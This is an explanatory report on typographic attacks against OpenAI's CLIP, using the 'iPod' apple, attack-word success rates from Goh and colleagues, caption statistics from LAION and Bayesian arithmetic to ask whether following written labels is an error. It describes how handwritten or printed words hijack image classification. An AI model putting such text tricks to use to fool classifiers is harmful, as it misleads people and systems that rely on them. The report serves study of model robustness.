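# Whether reading a label on an object is an error for image classifiers

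## The apple labelled "iPod" and how CLIP names objects

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a set of categories. Older classifiers relied on shapes, colours and textures. Some newer ones also respond to writing, so a word in the photograph can decide the answer. Researchers call it a typographic attack when someone adds text to an object or image to make the classifier answer with the thing the text names.

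In the standard example, from March 2021, researchers at OpenAI photographed a Granny Smith apple, then photographed it again with a handwritten note reading "iPod" attached. They gave both pictures to CLIP, a model OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP classified the bare apple as "Granny Smith" and the apple with the note as "iPod".

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the blog post that presented the experiment, named typographic attacks and stressed that they need "no more technology than pen and paper". Under the picture of the labelled apple, OpenAI wrote that the model "erroneously classifies it as an iPod in the zero-shot setting". The rest of this report is about whether "erroneously" is the right word. "Zero-shot" refers to the procedure that produced the answer, and the answer is hard to judge without knowing that procedure.

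Both photographs are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment. *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the open-source machine-learning toolkit AutoGluon, repeats it with six possible answers.

| Possible answer | Bare apple | Apple with "iPod" note |
|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 99.85% | 2.4% |
| iPod | 0.13% | 97.6% |
| library, pizza, toaster, dough | under 0.01% each | under 0.01% each |

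These percentages come from AutoGluon's rerun and may differ from those in OpenAI's own test. Gizmodo reported that in the original demonstration the model was more confident with the note attached than without it, whereas in AutoGluon's run the top score drops slightly. The size of the model, the list of possible answers and their exact wording can all change such figures. OpenAI's researchers concentrated on a mid-sized version of CLIP called RN50x4, while AutoGluon's developers did not specify which version they used. The switch from one answer to the other is robust, unlike the exact percentages.

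### How CLIP arrives at an answer

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two networks together so that a picture and its accompanying text have vectors pointing in similar directions.

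A conventional classifier has a fixed set of categories. Engineers train it on many pictures of each category, and it can answer only with those categories. With CLIP, the user supplies the categories as words after training and needs no example pictures of them, so the method is called zero-shot classification.

1. The user lists the class names, meaning the candidate answers that the classifier may give. For the apple these were "Granny Smith", "iPod" and the four others.
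2. The user turns each class name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a Granny Smith".
3. The text encoder computes a vector for each caption, and the image encoder computes one for the photograph.
4. The program measures how closely the photograph's vector matches each caption's vector and returns the class name with the best match.

*CHiLS* (2023), a paper on class names for CLIP, defines a prompt as any caption-like phrase into which one can insert a class name, and gives "A photo of a {}" as the standard one. Using this phrase improves accuracy considerably, because CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely a single noun. Radford and colleagues supplied 80 phrasings, whose vectors a user can average into one vector per class. AutoGluon's apple test used only the six class names, without prompts.

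The matching step has a simple formula. The probability that CLIP assigns to class name *c*, given picture *x*, is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s \cdot \cos(f(x),\, g(t_c))\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(s \cdot \cos(f(x),\, g(t_k))\big)}$$

Here *f* is the image encoder and *g* the text encoder, so *f(x)* is the picture's vector. The caption built from class name *c* is *t_c*, and *g(t_c)* is its vector. The function cos is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The index *k* runs over every class name on the list, and *s* is a positive scale factor. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, an operation called the softmax.

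Because of that division, the 97.6% for "iPod" is a share among six candidates, not an estimate of the chance that the object in the photograph is an iPod. If a user offered only "toaster" and "library" for the same apple, the two percentages would still add up to 100.

The scale factor matters more than one might expect. A set of online lecture notes, *CLIP*, describes it as the inverse of a "temperature" that controls how sharply the softmax separates good matches from poor ones. Its effect is visible in AutoGluon's numbers. Dividing the formula for one class name by the formula for another cancels the sum and leaves

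$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \exp\big(s \cdot [\cos(f(x), g(t_a)) - \cos(f(x), g(t_b))]\big)$$

For the bare apple, CLIP gave "Granny Smith" odds of about 795 to 1 over "iPod". With the note attached, it gave "iPod" odds of about 40 to 1 over "Granny Smith", so the note shifted the odds by a factor of roughly 32,000. If *s* were 100, "Granny Smith" would have led by 0.067 in cosine similarity without the note, and "iPod" would have led by 0.037 with it. The note would then have changed the difference between the two similarity scores by about 0.10, which the exponential turns into the 32,000-fold shift in odds.

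The vector for the picture with the note seems to have carried information about the apple as well as the note. "Granny Smith" still scored about 500 times higher than "dough", the highest-scoring of the four irrelevant names. This is a weak test, because none of the four is a fruit.

### Why CLIP can read

Nobody set out to teach CLIP to read. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the blog post, credits Radford as the person who "first observed that CLIP was learning to read". Here, "read" means only that letters in a picture push the picture's vector towards the meaning of the word they spell.

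The likely cause is the training task. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. At each step, the model received a large batch of images and texts and had to match them. Radford and colleagues compare a single step to a small classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. Many images online, such as book covers, shopfronts, concert posters and product shots, contain words that often appear in their captions too. If one of the 32,768 texts mentions a particular bakery and one of the images shows a sign with that bakery's name, the sign is nearly enough to match them. Training rewarded any use of written words that improved the matching, and nothing in the task marked those words as a worse clue than the appearance of the objects.

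Some of the findings of Goh and colleagues fit this account. OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English, and CLIP's reading ability is uneven as a result. The researchers found that CLIP responded to the meaning of "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" as well as "Thank You", presumably because some such words slipped through the filter. They found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although it could recognise the script. Such gaps would be expected in an ability picked up from whatever text happened to be in the photographs, but not in a general ability to decipher writing.

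The same researchers also made pictures of single words, ran them through the image encoder and compared the outputs. After they subtracted the average over all words, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", so the encoder grouped these pictures at least partly by meaning. They also found individual units in the network that respond to both a thing and its written name, such as one that responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

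If CLIP's reading comes from its training images, removing text from those images should make it more robust. *Less is More* (2023) trained CLIP models on data in which images with text were filtered out or the text was blurred, and reports that removing the text had this effect.

It is fairly clear that the note on the apple moved the photograph's vector towards captions containing the word "iPod", which was one of the six names on the list, and that the softmax turned this modest shift into a near-certain answer.

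### Beyond the apple

To test the attack on more than one photograph, Goh and colleagues automated it. They printed a chosen word at the same eight positions on each photograph and recorded how the classification changed. The model originally gave a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being "Chihuahua", with several other breeds close behind. After the word "pizza" was added, it gave "pizza" 83.7%. For a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it, the model gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

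They then ran the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 categories. The misleading word they added changed 7 to 8.5% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the target category became the model's top answer, and left out pictures that the model had already put in that category.

| Attack word | Target category | Success rate |
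|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. The success rates are high, but they don't measure how well an arbitrary word would work, because the researchers searched for effective words. They inspected the network for units sensitive to particular text and tried short ImageNet class names one after another. Even among the words they selected, the success rate ranged from about a third to nearly 100%.

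These rates also come from a different set-up than the apple example. The researchers measured them with a linear probe, a simple classifier they had trained on ImageNet categories, which takes CLIP's image vector as input and uses no captions or prompt. Goh and colleagues note that Chelsea Voss, one of the team, found that the attacks worked both with linear probes and zero-shot. So written words already affect CLIP's image vectors before any caption is compared with them.

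Later in the same month, Noever and Noever (2021) tried many variations by hand in *Reading Isn't Believing*, using the 1,000 ImageNet categories as class names. CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle", which they describe as missing from the list, also produced "bee", because CLIP picks the nearest available name even if it isn't the word on the object. When "Granny" was changed to "Grannie" in a label, by contrast, CLIP's answer followed the picture. Size also mattered. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did change it. Noever and Noever summarized the pattern as "read first, look later", though the small "bike" is an exception. Their evidence is a collection of single pictures, so it shows that CLIP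 can follow the text over the picture but not how often it does.

Later models still show the effect. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, attributes it to specialised components in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder and describes it as persisting across model sizes.

Goh and colleagues compared the attacks to the Stroop effect, the finding in psychology that people take longer and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. They gave CLIP pictures of this kind, with colours as the class names, and it had a very high error rate. The researchers point out that CLIP, unlike people, cannot slow down to get a hard item right.

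### Two descriptions of the same result

According to one view, reflected in OpenAI's caption under the apple, the model made a mistake by calling an apple an "iPod", and anyone with a pen could cause such a mistake. Later work on typographic attacks often takes this view; *Not What You Asked For*, for example, says that printed text "semantically overrides the model's visual judgment". Others point out that CLIP was given a handful of captions and scored how well each one fitted the photograph, and a photograph with "iPod" written in the middle may well fit a caption containing "iPod". On this view, users wanted CLIP to identify the object, but the task they gave it was to match captions to a photograph.

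## Choosing a caption and naming an object are different questions

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a weekly digest of AI safety research called the Alignment Newsletter, complained in issue 142 in 2021 that the phrase "typographic adversarial attack" makes CLIP sound "dumb". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, and Shah thought the phrase implied a more elementary mistake than the experiment had shown. As he described the test, CLIP is shown a Granny Smith with a piece of paper on it and has to complete a caption like "an image of ???" with one name from a fixed list.

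Shah therefore warned against saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod", which he considered too strong a claim for the evidence at the time. He wrote that CLIP might "know" (the scare quotes are his) that the picture contains an apple with a note on it and still end up with "iPod". He was suggesting that the picture's vector carries information about both the apple and the note, and that CLIP would identify the apple if given a different list of captions.

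### What a closed list does to the answer

In zero-shot classification, the model can only choose from the answers the user lists, and a small calculation shows how much the result depends on that list. The similarities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the scale factor *s* is 100, and the photograph of the labelled apple has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the caption "apple" and 0.30 with "iPod". The difference of 0.04, multiplied by 100, is 4, and e⁴ is about 54.6, so "iPod" gets 54.6 times the probability of "apple", or 98% of the total. If the user adds a third caption, "an apple with a label saying iPod", and its similarity is 0.32, the difference from "apple" is 0.06. Since e⁶ is about 403, the new caption gets 403 / (403 + 54.6 + 1), or about 88%.

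| Caption | Similarity (invented) | Share with two captions | Share with three captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.26 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| iPod | 0.30 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| an apple with a label saying iPod | 0.32 | not on the list | 87.9% |

The photograph and its similarity to "iPod" are the same in both columns. The share for "iPod" falls from 98% to 12% because the list now includes a caption that matches better. A softmax output of 98% means that one caption scored much higher than the others on the list, but it doesn't measure how well the photograph matches captions the user left out.

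The shares also don't show whether any of the captions fits well. If every similarity in the table were 0.10 lower, the shares would stay the same, because the common factor cancels when the formula divides by the sum. Two poor matches at 0.16 and 0.20 would give the same 98% for "iPod". To find out whether any name on the list suited the picture, a user would have to look at the similarities themselves.

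The size of the percentage also depends on the scale. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI let training adjust the scale, starting at about 14 and capping it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. At the starting value, the same similarities of 0.30 for "iPod" and 0.26 for "apple" would give 64% and 36%, so "iPod" would still rank first, but not with near-certainty.

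The longer list does not help "apple" against "iPod". The odds between those two captions depend only on their similarities to the image, so "iPod" leads "apple" by about 55 to 1 in both columns. The result changes in the user's favour only if the user counts "an apple with a label saying iPod" as an answer of "apple". That is a sensible decision, but the person who writes the list makes it, not CLIP.

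### Using a word and mentioning it

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, went further than Shah in a reply in the comments. He argued that these cases are attacks only "in the most generous interpretation possible", since CLIP can tell the difference. He thought it was to CLIP's credit that it could read text in a picture and match it to a caption of similar meaning. He blamed the class names. A single word is often ambiguous. For example, "crane" in ImageNet could mean the bird or the building machine, and "boxer" in a collection of pet photographs could just as well mean an athlete to a program with no other context.

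Branwen also pointed Shah to a Twitter thread in which better prompts fixed many of the errors. The next issue of the Alignment Newsletter credits the thread to Noa Nabeshima. In the thread, on 7 March 2021, Nabeshima attributed the errors partly to the use–mention distinction, an idea picked up from Branwen.

Philosophers distinguish between using a word to talk about a thing and talking about the word itself. In "Paris is crowded in August", the word names a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" is about the word, as the quotation marks around it show.

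A truthful description of the apple has to mention the word, because the word is there, as in "an apple with a note reading 'iPod'". But answering with the class name "iPod" uses the word to name the object, and so calls the apple an iPod. The caption that CLIP scores has no quotation marks or surrounding sentence, so the same four letters have to stand for both a picture of an iPod and a picture of the word. CLIP's text encoder also converts captions to lower case first, so it processes "ipod".

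One could object that a written label normally uses a word rather than just mentioning it. People write "sugar" on a jar to say what it contains, and the note on the apple is where such a label would be. Read as a label, the note is false. It could also be just a piece of paper with a word on it. That depends on what the person who stuck it there meant, which we can't tell from the photograph. Either way, "this is an iPod" is a false description of the object.

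There is some evidence that CLIP's text encoder responds to quotation marks, the usual sign that a word is being mentioned. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP did better on tests of reading text in pictures when they put quotation marks around the word or number in the caption. So adding quotation marks to *iPod* has some effect on the caption's vector. The experiment doesn't show that an unquoted word pushes CLIP away from pictures of writing, as it would have to for the result to apply to the apple.

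Shah accepted Branwen's point, writing in the next issue that the reworded prompts significantly reduce the errors and so show that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. This conclusion seems too quick. Nabeshima had tried a small set of pictures and admitted that the new prompt failed on some of those in OpenAI's post. A success also shows only that the longer caption scored higher, which could be because that caption contains both "apple" and "iPod" and the picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod".

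Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, suspect that CLIP matches written words roughly as a "bag of words", registering which words are present but not how they fit together. If that is right, "an iPod with a label saying apple" would score about as well on the photograph as "an apple with a label saying iPod". Offering CLIP both captions would be a much better test of whether it separates the object from the writing. If the two scored about the same, the vector would carry information about an apple and about the word "iPod" but little about which was the object and which was the label. Shah and Branwen don't discuss such a test in their exchange.

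The use–mention argument also doesn't apply to some of OpenAI's results, such as the piggy-bank answers. Nobody writes "$$$" to mention a piggy bank. Dollar signs and piggy banks are both associated with money, and that was enough to produce the answer. OpenAI called results like this "absurd classifications", which is hard to dispute here.

### The question CLIP learned to answer

The defence of "iPod" as a sensible reply is that OpenAI trained CLIP to pick the text that goes with a picture, and "iPod" goes with this one. The first part, about training, can be stated precisely.

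In each training step, exactly one of the *N* texts in the batch came with a given picture *x*. Let *p(t)* be how common a text *t* is in the whole collection, and *p(t | x)* how common it is among the texts that come with pictures like *x*. If text *t_i* is the true partner, the chance of drawing this particular set of texts is *p(t_i | x)* multiplied by *p(t_k)* for each of the others. Beforehand, every text is equally likely to be the partner, so Bayes' rule gives

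$$P(t_i \text{ came with } x) = \frac{p(t_i \mid x)\,/\,p(t_i)}{\sum_{k} p(t_k \mid x)\,/\,p(t_k)}$$

This has the same form as CLIP's own formula, with the ratio *p(t | x)/p(t)* in place of the exponential of the scaled similarity. A model that did the training task perfectly would therefore give each text a score proportional to that ratio, which measures how much more often the text appears beside such pictures than in general. The kind of object in the picture isn't in the formula, so it matters only so far as it affects what people write.

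Some invented counts show how the best caption for a picture can name something that isn't in it. Imagine 1,000 online pictures of fruit with "iPod" written on them. Suppose 300 come with the text "iPod" and 20 with the text "Granny Smith", and that "iPod" is twice as common as "Granny Smith" across the web. The ratio for "iPod" is then (300/20)/2 = 7.5 times the ratio for "Granny Smith", so "iPod" is the right answer to the training question, although none of the 1,000 pictures shows an iPod. It's believable that "iPod" would come out ahead with real counts too. Someone who sticks such a note on an apple and posts the photograph might well write "my new iPod" under it, and it's harder to imagine the caption "Granny Smith". Nabeshima makes essentially this point.

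Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each text, but found this difficult because pictures on the web come with such varied descriptions, comments and related text. They then switched to the easier task of matching whole texts to pictures. They had collected the 400 million pairs by searching for texts that included one of 500,000 queries. The queries covered the frequent words of English Wikipedia, the titles of its more popular articles and all the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its categories. A picture could therefore end up in the collection because its text contained the word "iPod", whether it showed the device, its box, an advertisement or a queue outside a shop.

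### How often captions repeat the writing in the picture

The second half of the claim, that "iPod" goes with a picture that has "iPod" written on it, depends on how people caption pictures. OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP, so nobody outside the company can count how often those captions repeat the writing in the picture. The best available substitute is LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures used to train OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

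Lin and colleagues ran a program that detects and reads text on all 1.99 billion pictures, then calculated the share of distinct words in each caption that also appear in the picture. If the caption were "Apple iPod nano 8GB silver" and the box in the picture read "iPod nano", the rate would be 40%. They also calculated a looser rate that accepts near-matches in spelling, since the program makes mistakes. The looser rate may include some accidental matches, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

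They did the same for two other collections. CC12M contains captioned web pictures its makers selected by rules, without CLIP. MMC4 places pictures within longer stretches of web text, which lowers the share of repeated words.

| Collection | Pictures containing text | Caption words also in the picture (exact) | Caption words also in the picture (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 54.60% | 15.42% | 30.46% |
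| CC12M | 37.06% | 6.21% | 16.75% |
| MMC4 | 50.20% | 2.88% | 5.75% |

In LAION-2B, about 664 million pictures contain text that shares at least one word with their caption. That is a third of all the pictures and 61% of those that contain text. The introduction to Lin and colleagues' paper puts the share at over 90% of captions, which the paper's own counts don't support. The paper also cites an earlier hand check of 500 samples by Maini and colleagues, which found that the text was closely related to the caption in 40% of cases.

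The LAION figures are circular, because LAION-2B keeps only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28. If CLIP gives high scores to captions that repeat the writing in a picture, the filter will favor such pairs, and the overlap in LAION-2B will be higher than on the web at large. The lower figures for CC12M fit this, although the two collections differ in other ways too. OpenAI cannot have filtered CLIP's own training data this way, because CLIP did not exist yet. The overlap in that data may therefore be closer to that of CC12M, but this is a guess.

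Lin and colleagues tested whether CLIP favours such pairs. They took LAION pictures containing text, painted over the words that also appeared in the caption, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and had OpenAI's CLIP score the pairs again. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over an equal area in random places lowered it only to 0.334, so damage to the image can't explain the drop. With similarities scaled by 100, a fall of 0.0365 cuts a caption's odds against a rival caption whose score is unchanged by a factor of about 38.

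Pictures that never contained any text scored 0.322 on average, well above the pictures whose text Lin and colleagues had removed. Many captions of pictures with text therefore seem to be about the text, with little else in the picture to support them. Some pairs, however, scored higher once the writing was gone, for example where it was a watermark or the name "EMILY" on a bag. In these pairs the text is on the object but the caption is about something else, which makes them the closest cases in these data to the note on the apple.

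To see whether the overlap teaches a model to read, Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch, each on three million LAION pairs, and tested them on ImageNet. They used two image encoder designs, and the table gives the results for RN50.

| Three million training pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| Pictures contain text, but none of it is in the caption | 19.3% |
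| At least 30% of the caption's words are in the picture | 3.1% |
| All of the caption's words are in the picture | 1.2% |

All the accuracies are low because three million pairs is very little data for CLIP, but the comparison is still informative. Text in the pictures did almost no harm when the captions were about something else. When the captions repeated the text, the models became good at matching written words and very bad at recognising objects. Captions that are entirely repeated in the picture also tend to be short, which may explain some of the drop in object recognition.

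So the explanation from training is fairly well supported. CLIP learned from web pictures whose captions often repeat the words shown in them, and its scores reflect this. The evidence is weaker for the labelled apple. In 39% of the LAION pictures with text, the caption repeats none of it. Photographs of fruit with false notes on them must be very rare, and nobody knows what captions they usually have. CLIP's answer for the apple is extrapolated from other kinds of pictures, so we can't assume it is correct even as a choice of caption.

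### Does the training question decide what is correct?

Even if "iPod" is the most likely text to accompany the photograph, it isn't necessarily the correct answer to give the user. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, so when someone burns toast, it works as its makers designed it to. The people in the kitchen still rightly call it a false alarm, because they installed it to warn them of fires.

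Radford and colleagues designed CLIP's training objective around predicting whether a picture and a text belong together, and they "reuse this capability" for classification. People who reuse it may want different things. A shop that uses a camera to identify fruit at the checkout needs to charge for an apple even if it has an "iPod" label on it, so "iPod" is the wrong answer there, whatever caption the picture might have had on the web. Someone who remembers the joke and searches their photographs for "iPod" would be glad to find the same picture. CLIP could give the picture the same score for "iPod" in both cases, and that would be an error for the shop but not for the person searching.

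Lin and colleagues also found that training on pictures with text can help or hurt a model, depending on the questions it has to answer. They trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, on several selections of three million LAION pairs. Compared with training on a random selection, training only on pictures with text raised BLIP's score from 15.4% to 19.1% on questions about the writing in pictures, but lowered it from 71.1% to 68.9% on general questions about photographs.

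Defenders of "iPod" can still reasonably reply that the user's purpose counts against the model only if the user has conveyed it, and a bare list of class names barely does. Radford and colleagues write that zero-shot use "relies on task description", and complain that the makers of many datasets chose their class names somewhat haphazardly. They blame CLIP's trouble with "boxer" on missing context, and fix it by adding "a type of pet" to the caption. One could treat "iPod" the same way.

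CLIP's design strengthens this reply. A person who reads the list "Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster, dough" sees that it is a list of kinds of things and concludes that the question is what kind of thing is in the picture. CLIP cannot draw that conclusion because its text encoder processes each caption separately, so the vector for "iPod" is the same whether or not "Granny Smith" is on the list. The image encoder processes the photograph without any caption, so it produces the same vector for a user who wants the writing read and for one who wants it ignored. A user can convey the purpose only through the wording of each caption, and in AutoGluon's version of the apple test that wording was one or two words long.

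Those who call the answer an error can reply that the wording is often clearer than that. The usual prompt is "A photo of a {label}.", which Radford and colleagues recommend because it helps specify that the text is about the content of the image. "A photo of an iPod" is a false caption for the apple, even if it is a likely one. Defenders could say that the written word is also part of the content, but the caption would then have to mean "a photo of the word iPod", which is not how people use the phrase.

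The linear probe in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* is a bigger problem for the defence. It was trained on a great many ImageNet images paired with the correct answers, so its task was very clearly defined. Its predictions still followed the added words, and an unclear caption can't be the reason because the probe used no captions. Defenders can only point out that the probe works on vectors shaped by caption matching, which explains the error but hardly excuses it.

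Radford and colleagues report that CLIP gets 76.2% of ImageNet right without training on its pictures, and they count this as success at classification. If choosing the best caption counts as naming the object in those cases, it is hard to argue that CLIP was only choosing a caption when the best caption doesn't name the object.

Stanislav Fort, whose experiment Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, added a handwritten label with the correct category to each test picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100% because it tends to follow written words, which is also why it answered "iPod" for the apple. Anyone who calls the apple a failure of object recognition should hesitate to call the 100% a success at it, because a user who wanted to know what the pixels of the animal show would learn very little from a label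 reading "deer".

It is hard to say what such a user would want from CIFAR-10. Radford and colleagues note that researchers created many popular image datasets mainly as benchmarks for general methods, and that it is unclear what "real" task CIFAR-10 measures. When a test has no actual user, its designers set its purpose by deciding which answers to accept.

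## When the text on an object is good evidence of what it is

In everyday life, people often identify things by reading the text on or beside them, though the designers of a test can rule that it doesn't count. They recognize decaffeinated coffee by its packet and a dentist's door by the plate next to it. Whether a classifier should do the same depends partly on how well the text on an object indicates what the object is, which varies greatly between objects.

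### Five objects with writing on them

| Object | What its looks settle | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical white bottles, one printed "shampoo" and one "conditioner" | Both are bottles, probably from a bathroom | Which is which |
| A shop front with a "Bakery" sign | It is a shop; bread in the window would suggest the trade | The trade, even when the window is dark |
| A closed box printed "iPod" | It is a box of a certain size | Which product the box was made for |
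| An apple with a variety sticker | It is an apple, of one of several possible varieties | The variety |
| An apple with a handwritten "iPod" note | It is an apple | Nothing about the fruit, perhaps something about the person who wrote the note |

If two bottles differ only in the word printed on them, a classifier that ignored text would be right half the time, by chance, and a sharper photograph wouldn't help. The word shows which bottle is which, even though it is printed on the plastic and names the liquid inside. People usually ignore this difference between container and contents when they speak, so someone who asks for the shampoo expects to be handed a bottle.

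"A box" is certainly a true description of a closed iPod box, but "an iPod" is true only if there is one inside. Neither the look of the box nor the printing on it can guarantee that, since the owner may have kept the box for old cables. The printing is good evidence of what the manufacturer packed and weaker evidence of what is there now. Labels on bottles have the same weakness because people refill bottles, and so do shop signs, because a barber may take over a bakery and leave the old sign up for months.

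An apple's looks are enough to identify it as an apple, and the variety sticker adds whether it is a Gala or a Fuji, two reddish varieties that many shoppers would struggle to tell apart. The sticker is therefore unnecessary when the class names are "apple" and "pear", but it provides most of the evidence when they are "Gala" and "Fuji".

Only the handwritten note contradicts what anyone can see.

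### Weighing the word against the looks

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes these judgements more exact. Let *a* and *b* be two classes that an object might belong to, *v* its visual appearance and *w* the word written on it. Then

$$\frac{P(a \mid v, w)}{P(b \mid v, w)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \times \frac{P(v \mid a)}{P(v \mid b)} \times \frac{P(w \mid a)}{P(w \mid b)}$$

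The left-hand side is the odds of *a* against *b* given both the appearance and the word. On the right, *P(a)/P(b)* is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing either. The examples below assume equal priors, so this factor is 1. The ratio with *v* compares how often things of each class look like this, and the ratio with *w* compares how often they carry this word.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if text and appearance are independent given the class. For example, white shampoo bottles would have to carry the word "shampoo" as often as blue ones.

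All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Looks | Word | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle printed "shampoo" | 1 to 1 | 98 to 1 for shampoo | 98 to 1 for shampoo |
| Apple, honestly placed "iPod" note | 1,000,000 to 1 for apple | 50,000 to 1 for iPod | 20 to 1 for apple |
| Apple, "iPod" written regardless of the object | 1,000,000 to 1 for apple | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 for apple |

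The 98 to 1 ratio could arise if the word "shampoo" appears on 98% of shampoo bottles and, because of factory mistakes or refills at home, on 1% of conditioner bottles. The prior hardly matters here, because even if the household owned twice as many bottles of conditioner as of shampoo, the odds would still be 49 to 1 that a bottle labelled "shampoo" held shampoo.

A sincerely written note on the apple is strong evidence that it is an iPod because, on these figures, people who label things sincerely would be 50,000 times as likely to write "iPod" on an iPod as on an apple. The object is still more likely to be an apple, by 20 to 1, because its looks are stronger evidence than the note. If the writer puts "iPod" on whatever is at hand, the word appears equally often on apples and on iPods, so the ratio is 1 and the note is no evidence of what the object is.

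Usually nobody knows whether the writer was honest or joking, and even a small share of jokers greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose honest labellers write "iPod" on half of all iPods and on one apple in 100,000, a ratio of 50,000 to 1, while jokers write it on half of all objects of any kind. If one writer in a hundred is a joker, the word appears on 50% of iPods and about 0.5% of apples, so the ratio is only about 100 to 1. Roughly, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the share of jokers. This is a good reason to trust factory printing more than handwriting, because far fewer people can print a false word on a thousand bottles than can write one on a scrap of paper.

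The same arithmetic can be applied to CLIP. In AutoGluon's rerun of the apple test, the note shifted the odds towards "iPod" by a factor of about 32,000, close to the invented weight of an honest note. But CLIP's odds for "Granny Smith" over "iPod" were only about 795 to 1 on the bare apple. If they had been a million to 1, the same shift would have left "Granny Smith" ahead by about 31 to 1. So it is at least as fair to say that CLIP gave the apple's appearance too little weight as to say that it gave the word too much. The comparison is rough, since it concerns a single photograph and CLIP's odds depend on its scale factor. With a scale of 100, million-to-one odds need a gap of 0.138 in cosine similarity, about twice the gap for the bare apple.

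The independence assumption can also fail when one cause produces both clues. Suppose every Coca-Cola can is red and carries the name, one in 1,000 cans of other drinks is a counterfeit that copies both, and no other can has either. The colour favours Coca-Cola by 1,000 to 1, and so does the name. Multiplying the two counts the same evidence twice and gives a million to 1. The true figure is 1,000 to 1, because the same counterfeits have both the colour and the name.

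### Telling shops and drinks apart

Well before CLIP, researchers were adding text readers to image classifiers because some categories look alike. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating Scene Text and Visual Appearance for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, used two collections of photographs. Con-Text, compiled by Karaoglu and colleagues, has 24,255 pictures of business premises in 28 categories, such as bakery, pharmacy and pawnshop. Drink Bottle, which Bai and colleagues compiled, has 18,488 pictures in 20 categories, such as root beer, vodka and Guinness. The Drink Bottle categories are names of drinks, but the pictures mostly show bottles and cans, so the correct answer for a container is the drink it holds.

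Their system works in four steps:

1. An image network called GoogLeNet, which had already learned from ImageNet, turns the photograph into a vector.
2. A separate program finds and reads the words in the photograph.
3. Each word becomes a vector too, arranged so that words of similar meaning have similar vectors.
4. The system gives each word a weight according to how well it fits the picture, combines the words and the picture, and chooses a category.

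Bai and colleagues compared this with the image network alone. They split the pictures into thirds and tested on each third after training on the other two. They scored the results by mean average precision, which ranks all the test pictures by their score for each category, measures how concentrated the correct ones are near the top, and averages the result over categories. It is 100% if every correct picture ranks above every wrong one.

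| Category | Image network alone | With words read |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| Bakery | 80.4% | 89.6% |
| Pawnshop | 30.6% | 87.0% |
| Steakhouse | 21.9% | 74.3% |
| Discount house | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Pepsi Cola | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Root beer | 61.9% | 76.8% |
| Cream soda | 32.4% | 52.5% |
| All 28 kinds of business | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| All 20 drinks | 63.1% | 72.8% |

We would expect this pattern from the Bayesian account. The words nearly triple the score for a pawnshop, which looks much like any other shop with goods in the window, but add little for theatres and Pepsi cans, which are recognisable without them.

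The words alone were far from enough. Bai and colleagues also compared the classifiers on only the pictures in which the program had found text. On the businesses, the image network scored 51.7%, a classifier that had only the words scored 46.1%, and the two together scored 78.0%. Such a large gain means that the two tend to make mistakes on different pictures, which fits the independence assumption reasonably well but doesn't prove it.

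Some of the improvement does not come from reading. On Con-Text pictures without text, the full system scored 71.7%, against 65.8% for the image network alone. This surprised Bai and colleagues, who suggest that the extra training signals in their system may have improved its image network. On pictures with text, the score rose from 52.8% to 79.0%, so most of the gain there probably comes from the words.

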